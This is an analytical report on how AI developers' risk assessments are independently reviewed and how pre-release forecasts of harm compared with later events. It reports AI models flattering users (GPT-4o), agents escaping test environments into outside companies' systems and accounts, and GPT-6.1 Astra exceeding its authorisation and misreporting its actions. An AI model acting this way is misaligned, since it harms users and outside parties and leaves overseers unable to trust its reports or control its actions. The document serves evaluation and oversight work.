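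Anthropic has since started giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees, as it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six people, with company computers, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026). They can publish without approval, and Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model design. If METR thinks the company has cut too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was cut, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

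METR is the only evaluator on these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (2026) describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information than METR but can also publish freely. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

**Redaction.** Better access for reviewers doesn't always help the public judge the evidence. For the November review, METR spent 11 weeks examining private data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing, and METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.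 Anyone applying Ord's formula to METR's work would have to guess the chance of a flaw without seeing most of the argument.

**Payment.** Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, suggests that this independence matters. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Under Anthropic's arrangement, the AI company still chooses its evaluator, and an evaluator that takes no money may still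 depend on the company for access.

Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August 2026, and METR's reviews of it came out 67 and 83 days later. By then, the company had finished training two newer internal models, according to the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The faster AI improves, the more out of date a review is when it appears. Giving reviewers permanent access may shorten the delay, because they don't have to start again each time.

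The small number of reviewers also limits the checks. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026), Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice, while six people can review only a small part of what one AI company produces. His firm sells security services, so he may have an interest in more auditing, but his point about numbers is hard to dispute, since the August report alone had 186 pages.

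### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain has required one for every offshore oil and gas platform since the 1990s, following the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people in 1988. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments an AI developer could make. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it are strong enough to stop one, or that the model can be trusted not to cause one even though it could.

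Anthropic's risk reports work much like safety cases, so by 2026 both supporters and critics of safety cases could point to real examples. Supporters can say that writing the argument down made it possible to check. METR could list 23 specific problems in its first review because Anthropic had made specific claims, and the company then fixed many of them.

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, had raised the main objection years earlier. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, so she would rather have them try to show that it is unsafe. The inquiry into the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 supports her view. The Nimrod's safety case missed the danger that destroyed it, and the inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Relying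 on weeks or months of uneventful use, as METR did, is less careless because METR also ran tests, but such a short record is weak evidence against a disaster that would be rare even if the risk were real.

Ord and colleagues recommend a remedy that could be part of a safety case. One team makes an objective assessment, another team, acting as devil's advocates, tries to demonstrate a risk, and the two teams then take turns criticising each other's work. A developer could publish what both teams write.

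Anthropic's 2025 argument relied heavily on the model's inability to handle long, complex tasks. By March 2026, METR considered the evidence for such limits very thin. The argument therefore depended more on the claim that the model behaves well, which is harder to check when a model can recognise that it is being tested.

### Reviews of research proposals and papers

Most specialists seem to want outside checks. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts to judge 27 ways of reducing risk. The three that did best were third-party audits of models before deployment, risk assessments before deployment and safety incident reporting. More than 60% of the experts agreed that these would be effective in each of the four areas of risk covered. The survey measured opinion, and few of the experts could have seen an audit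 of a frontier model at the time.

Universities and conferences had already tried reviewing the consequences of AI work before it went ahead. In 2020, Stanford's Ethics and Society Review began asking researchers who applied for certain AI grants to describe how their projects might harm society and how they would reduce that harm. A panel from several disciplines discussed the statement with them, and they received the money only after completing the process. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that all the researchers who answered their survey would use the process again. They also found that 58% thought it had influenced the design of their project, though with so few respondents the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 77%.

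In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact. It received more than 9,000 papers and rejected four on ethical grounds. The following year, it replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist.

The Stanford panel met researchers before their work began, when plans were easy to change, and it could withhold funding. The conference reviewers saw finished papers, and rejecting one did not undo the research. Most reviews of AI risk reports so far have also come late, when the model was already in use.

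### What the law requires by December 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 that includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The legal duties come from other sources.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess these risks before putting a model on the market, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and send a report to the EU's AI Office. They must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched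 for evaluators and found none.

In California, developers of the largest models have had to publish a safety framework since January 2026. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law doesn't require them to hire an auditor, so a company can comply by reporting that no outsider was involved.

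New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act has similar rules on safety frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. These duties begin on 1 January 2027.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI that discriminates against protected groups, even unintentionally, in hiring, promotion and dismissal. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for these decisions. The amendment doesn't require an assessment before use, but an employer that skips one may not find out that its software discriminates until an applicant complains.

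## How well have forecasts made before release held up?

A reviewer can find weak evidence behind a forecast, as METR did in Anthropic's reports, but only later events can show whether the forecast was right. Five cases between 2019 and 2026 allow at least a partial comparison of forecasts with later events.

| Case | What people expected | What happened | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
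| GPT-2, February 2019 | Fake news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam | OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse in nine months, and fake journalists appeared with later models | The text was still unreliable, and the forecast had no date |
| AI fakes in elections, January 2024 | False information, made worse by AI, could disrupt elections within two years | Few AI fakes, and many more made without AI | Making a fake was already cheap, while reaching and persuading voters was hard |
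| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A subtle improvement | The model flattered its users, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days | No test measured flattery, and users in the trial liked the update |
| Tests of AI agents, July to September 2026 | No published forecast of harm from the tests | Agents reached outside organisations' real systems | Analysts had concentrated on what happens after release |
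| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model would exceed its authority and misreport its actions | OpenAI didn't release it | Nobody can observe the outcome |

### GPT-2 and the feared misuses

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a piece of text for a page or more, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) listed four ways people might misuse it: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI published a much smaller version and held back the full model.

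OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full one in November. In August, it wrote that malicious use of the latest version, or a finding by a research partner, could still change its release plan. The partners' findings were mixed. People surveyed by Cornell University gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. But in November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases.

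The forecast was therefore right about the model's abilities but, as far as anyone could see, wrong about how people would use it. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as the text became more reliable, and it conceded that it couldn't know of every threat. The nine months also ended on the day the full model came out, so OpenAI had only watched the public use smaller versions, and its finding was a poor test of a warning about the largest.

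The next model, GPT-3, ran on OpenAI's own servers, so the company could see much more of how people used it. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI stopped hundreds of people who had tried to misuse GPT-3. The company had worried most about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. The misuse it found was much more varied and included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play, which had featured less prominently in its risk assessments.

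OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's answers as a safeguard, because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study found that the limit had little effect on how often people broke OpenAI's rules. The company came to believe instead that short posts making misleading content look popular could be the greater risk.

The fake news articles that OpenAI warned about in 2019 did eventually appear. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported stopping in October 2026. The operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 stories for small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. This closely matches two of the four misuses OpenAI listed in 2019, but it came seven years later and with far better models. The list was accurate as a warning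 about language models in general, but it overestimated the danger as a reason to hold back GPT-2. It also gave no dates, so a year without such misuse could not disprove it.

### AI fakes in the 2024 elections

The forecast for the 2024 elections did have a date. In January of that year, the World Economic Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024) ranked false information as the most severe risk of the next two years. It quoted the Forum's warning, in its annual risk report, that false information "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies". It also said that AI was magnifying the danger. *Don't Panic Yet*, a later review of the evidence, cites a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

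After the elections, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 uses of AI in a database compiled by the magazine WIRED. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they report that 39 involved no attempt to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice used a copy of it to talk to voters. They estimated that someone could have made content similar to each of the other 39 without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. They also cite a count of false claims about the American election in which simple fakes, such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, were seven times as common as AI fakes.

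The best-known AI fake of 2024 was a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. A voice impersonator could have made the same recording. The consultant who commissioned it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the scheme.

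These counts include only the fakes that somebody noticed, and Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reached a similar conclusion, but it had its own reasons to. It said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated, according to Silicon Republic's *Meta claims AI content made up less than 1pc of election misinformation*. That figure excludes anything the fact-checkers didn't see.

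The forecasters seem to have concentrated on the wrong step, the making of fakes. A fake changes a vote only if someone makes it and a voter sees it, believes it and votes differently because of it. If a campaign makes 100 fakes, each reaches 1,000 people, and one viewer in 1,000 votes differently, 100 votes change. If AI lets the campaign make 1,000 fakes for the same money, 1,000 votes change only if ten times as many people watch. If the same people split their attention among more fakes, the total stays near 100.

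Evidence on the later steps already existed. *Don't Panic Yet* cites an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. Language models can change people's opinions in experiments, sometimes substantially, but researchers paid those participants to talk to the model, while a campaign would have to find voters willing to do so unpaid.

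A predicted harm may also fail to occur because people heeded the warning. Meta said its image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of leading American politicians in the month before the 2024 election. Most of those requests may have been harmless, and anyone determined could have used another tool, so the refusals probably explain only a small part of why the harm did not occur. Their effect can't be measured directly, because there was no comparable election without them.

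The forecast was also too vague to score, because it covered all false information, whether or not AI had produced it, and didn't define "radically disrupt". In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after reports of a covert campaign on TikTok. The reports mainly concerned coordinated accounts and undeclared promotion, not deepfakes. Under the forecast's wording, Romania could be counted as a success or left out.

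### The 2026 midterms

Spending on AI-generated political ads in the United States rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million by the midterm elections of November 2026, according to Wesleyan Media Project figures cited in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. One ad showed the Texas Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon, but he won his race.

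KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money spent on the ads supported Republicans, many of whom lost. The Democratic strategist Basil Smikle told the broadcaster that the ads may have failed to sway voters partly because they were often absurd. The election results alone can't confirm that the ads failed, because polls had already predicted a Democratic landslide. The ads might have won or lost Republicans a few votes. Researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and didn't see the ads to find out.

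Foreign campaigns also struggled to find an audience. CNA reports that three China-linked groups of accounts got most of their attention from their own circles. A Russian operation published more than 150,000 posts, and the Iranian articles were mostly about relations between the two countries, not the midterms. In 2023, OpenAI and outside researchers predicted that language models would be useful to propagandists and would "likely transform online influence operations", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tackles AI propaganda generated with tools like ChatGPT*. The first prediction has come true. There is little sign yet of the second, if transforming an operation means making it more effective, though experts told CNA that some interference may not have come to light.

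Votes may also be the wrong thing to measure. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat is a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results can't show. KPBS cites a survey in which about 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the election, but this doesn't show whether people trust institutions less than they would have without AI. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, write that fundamental questions about the technology's reliability and effectiveness remain open.

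The midterms also produced a forecast that can be tested in 2028. The Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser told KPBS that by then voters would not be able to tell AI ads from others. Researchers could show people both kinds and see whether they can pick out the AI ads more often than by guessing. Even if he is right, the experience of 2024 suggests that more realistic ads won't necessarily change more votes.

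### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

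OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what the company knew before it launched the update. The standard tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few testers were uneasy, and it chose to launch.

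The trial failed because it shared a bias with the training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company then tested the update by asking whether users liked it, so a larger trial of the same kind would have produced the same result with more confidence.

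Suppose a new version of the example agent praises every purchase its customers suggest. A thousand customers try it for a week, and most prefer it to the old version. A customer who bought an $800 coat she can't afford will regret it when the bill arrives, after the trial ends.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers there were studying emotional reliance, but the update did not have to pass a test for either. The company therefore knew about the harm in general but failed to forecast it for this release.

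OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and promised to block launches based on people's judgement, even when the metrics look good. That seems sensible, but the case doesn't show how much weight the testers' unease deserved. If testers feel that something is slightly off before half of all updates, and most of those updates turn out fine, their unease is a weak warning. OpenAI hasn't published how often such unease is followed by problems, and it wrote its account of this case after the event.

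### Harm done by the tests

Developers test for dangerous abilities so they can prevent harm after release, but some tests in 2026 caused harm themselves. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the agents also compromised outside accounts while trying to complete their task. Another OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system database, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

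An agent that was supposed to work offline during training reached a public chatbot on 20 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models until it had further safeguards.

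OpenAI does not appear to have published a forecast of how these tests could affect outsiders. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the evaluation, so its losses were an externality of the safety work. An analyst therefore has to treat a test as a small deployment and ask what the model could reach if the barriers around it failed, and how long it would take someone to notice and stop the model.

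The losses from a faulty system depend heavily on how long it takes to stop it. Even with a limit of $50 per conversation, a faulty version of the example agent could spend about $52 million in two and a half hours.

These incidents show that more realistic tests carry more risk. A test with real tools and network access better predicts what an agent will do, but it also gives the agent more ways to affect people outside. The incidents don't show that developers should test less, since a company that skipped the evaluations would first see the same behaviour among its customers.

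### GPT-6.1 Astra and the selection problem

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In tests, the model went beyond what users had authorised without asking and didn't always report its actions accurately. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. The model also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI didn't name.

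The model had improved in another way, because it was less likely to give up before finishing a task. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to train an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. OpenAI plans to find out what caused the decline and keep working on the model.

Cancelling a planned launch is expensive, so OpenAI's decision to do so is good evidence that it believed its forecast. The decision can't show whether the forecast was right, because nobody sees the outcome a developer feared when it withholds a system. Customers might have suffered thousands of unauthorised purchases, or the bank's checks and customers' own supervision might have caught nearly all of them.

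This selection problem affects the whole record of forecasts as well as single cases. Suppose developers assess 100 systems, withhold 36 and release 64, of which 4 turn out to be harmful. Two very different situations could produce that record.

| | Good forecasts, many dangerous systems | Useless forecasts, few dangerous systems |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful systems among the 100 | 20 | 6 |
| Harmful systems withheld | 16 | 2 |
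| Harmless systems withheld | 20 | 34 |
| Harmful systems released | 4 of 64 | 4 of 64 |

In the first situation, developers used forecasts to hold back 80% of the harmful systems. In the second, their decisions were no better than chance. The public sees 4 failures in 64 releases in both cases, because it can count the harmful systems that were released, like the GPT-4o update, but not the harmless ones that developers held back. The election warnings were easier to check because AI tools were available in 2024, so anyone could see that the feared disruption did not happen.

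Lenders have the same difficulty, since a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Some banks approve a few applicants they would normally refuse to see whether they repay. An AI developer can do something similar by giving a model it has doubts about to a small group, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. This is reasonable if the worst outcome is some bad orders that the developer can refund, but it would be reckless if the forecast were of a catastrophe.

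Another, indirect way to check the forecast for GPT-6.1 Astra is to look at its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released earlier in September. If the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed had accurately predicted how often the older model would overstep its authority in real use, the forecast for the newer one would be more believable. The summer's incidents show that OpenAI's agents can exceed their limits outside a simulation, but Mint reports that the 20 September incident involved a different model.

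### Errors about how fast AI improves

Forecasting the consequences of an AI system often requires forecasting what AI will be able to do, which forecasters have tended to underestimate. In 2021, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on difficult mathematics problems one year ahead. They expected the best AI system to solve about 13%, and it solved about 50%. However, they overestimated progress on robustness, the ability to withstand images altered to fool a system.

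In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of predictions, held a tournament for subject experts and people with excellent forecasting records. It asked them for the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The AI experts put it at 8.6% and the skilled forecasters at 2.3%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. Events with a 2.3% chance do happen, so this result alone can't show that the forecasts were wrong, but the large miss on the mathematics problems also suggests that forecasters underestimated AI progress.

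An error of this kind carries over directly into a risk model. Suppose the example agent's developer thinks there is a 2% chance that, within a year, fraudsters will have software that can impersonate shops convincingly. If the software arrives, every scenario that depends on it is fifty times as likely as the model implied.

Those who warned about elections made the opposite mistake. They correctly expected realistic fakes but overestimated their effect on voters. Underestimating an ability and overestimating its effects could cancel out in a total, but a developer has no reason to expect that, because the two errors concern different steps and come from different people. Recording a separate forecast for each step is safer and lets analysts see later whether they misjudged the software, the criminals or the victims.

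### Forecasts that anyone could check

None of the five cases began with a published forecast that gave an event, a probability and a date. OpenAI's 2019 list had no probabilities or dates, and the World Economic Forum gave a two-year period but no measure of disruption. OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o update that it had expected a fairly subtle change. OpenAI hasn't published how often it thought GPT-6.1 Astra would overstep its authority in real use.

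The clearest exception is OpenAI's deployment simulation, where researchers registered numerical forecasts for 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4. Because the forecasts were registered, outsiders can tell that one was too low by a factor of 21. The forecasts didn't cover how much harm the behaviours would cause.

The example agent's developer could write a forecast of harm in the same way, such as "there is a 20% chance that, 90 days after release, more than 500 of 10,000 randomly chosen shops will be spending over an hour a week on the agent's messages". Someone independent could run the survey. A common score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. The 20% forecast would score 0.04 if the result is no and 0.64 if it is yes. A forecast of 50% would always score 0.25.

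A single result can't show whether 20% was the right figure. If the developer makes 50 such forecasts at 20%, about ten should come true, and if 25 do, the developer is too optimistic. Checking this would take several releases, and the developer would have to publish its misses. It would also have to keep scoring forecasts about versions it modified or delayed, or the selection problem would return.
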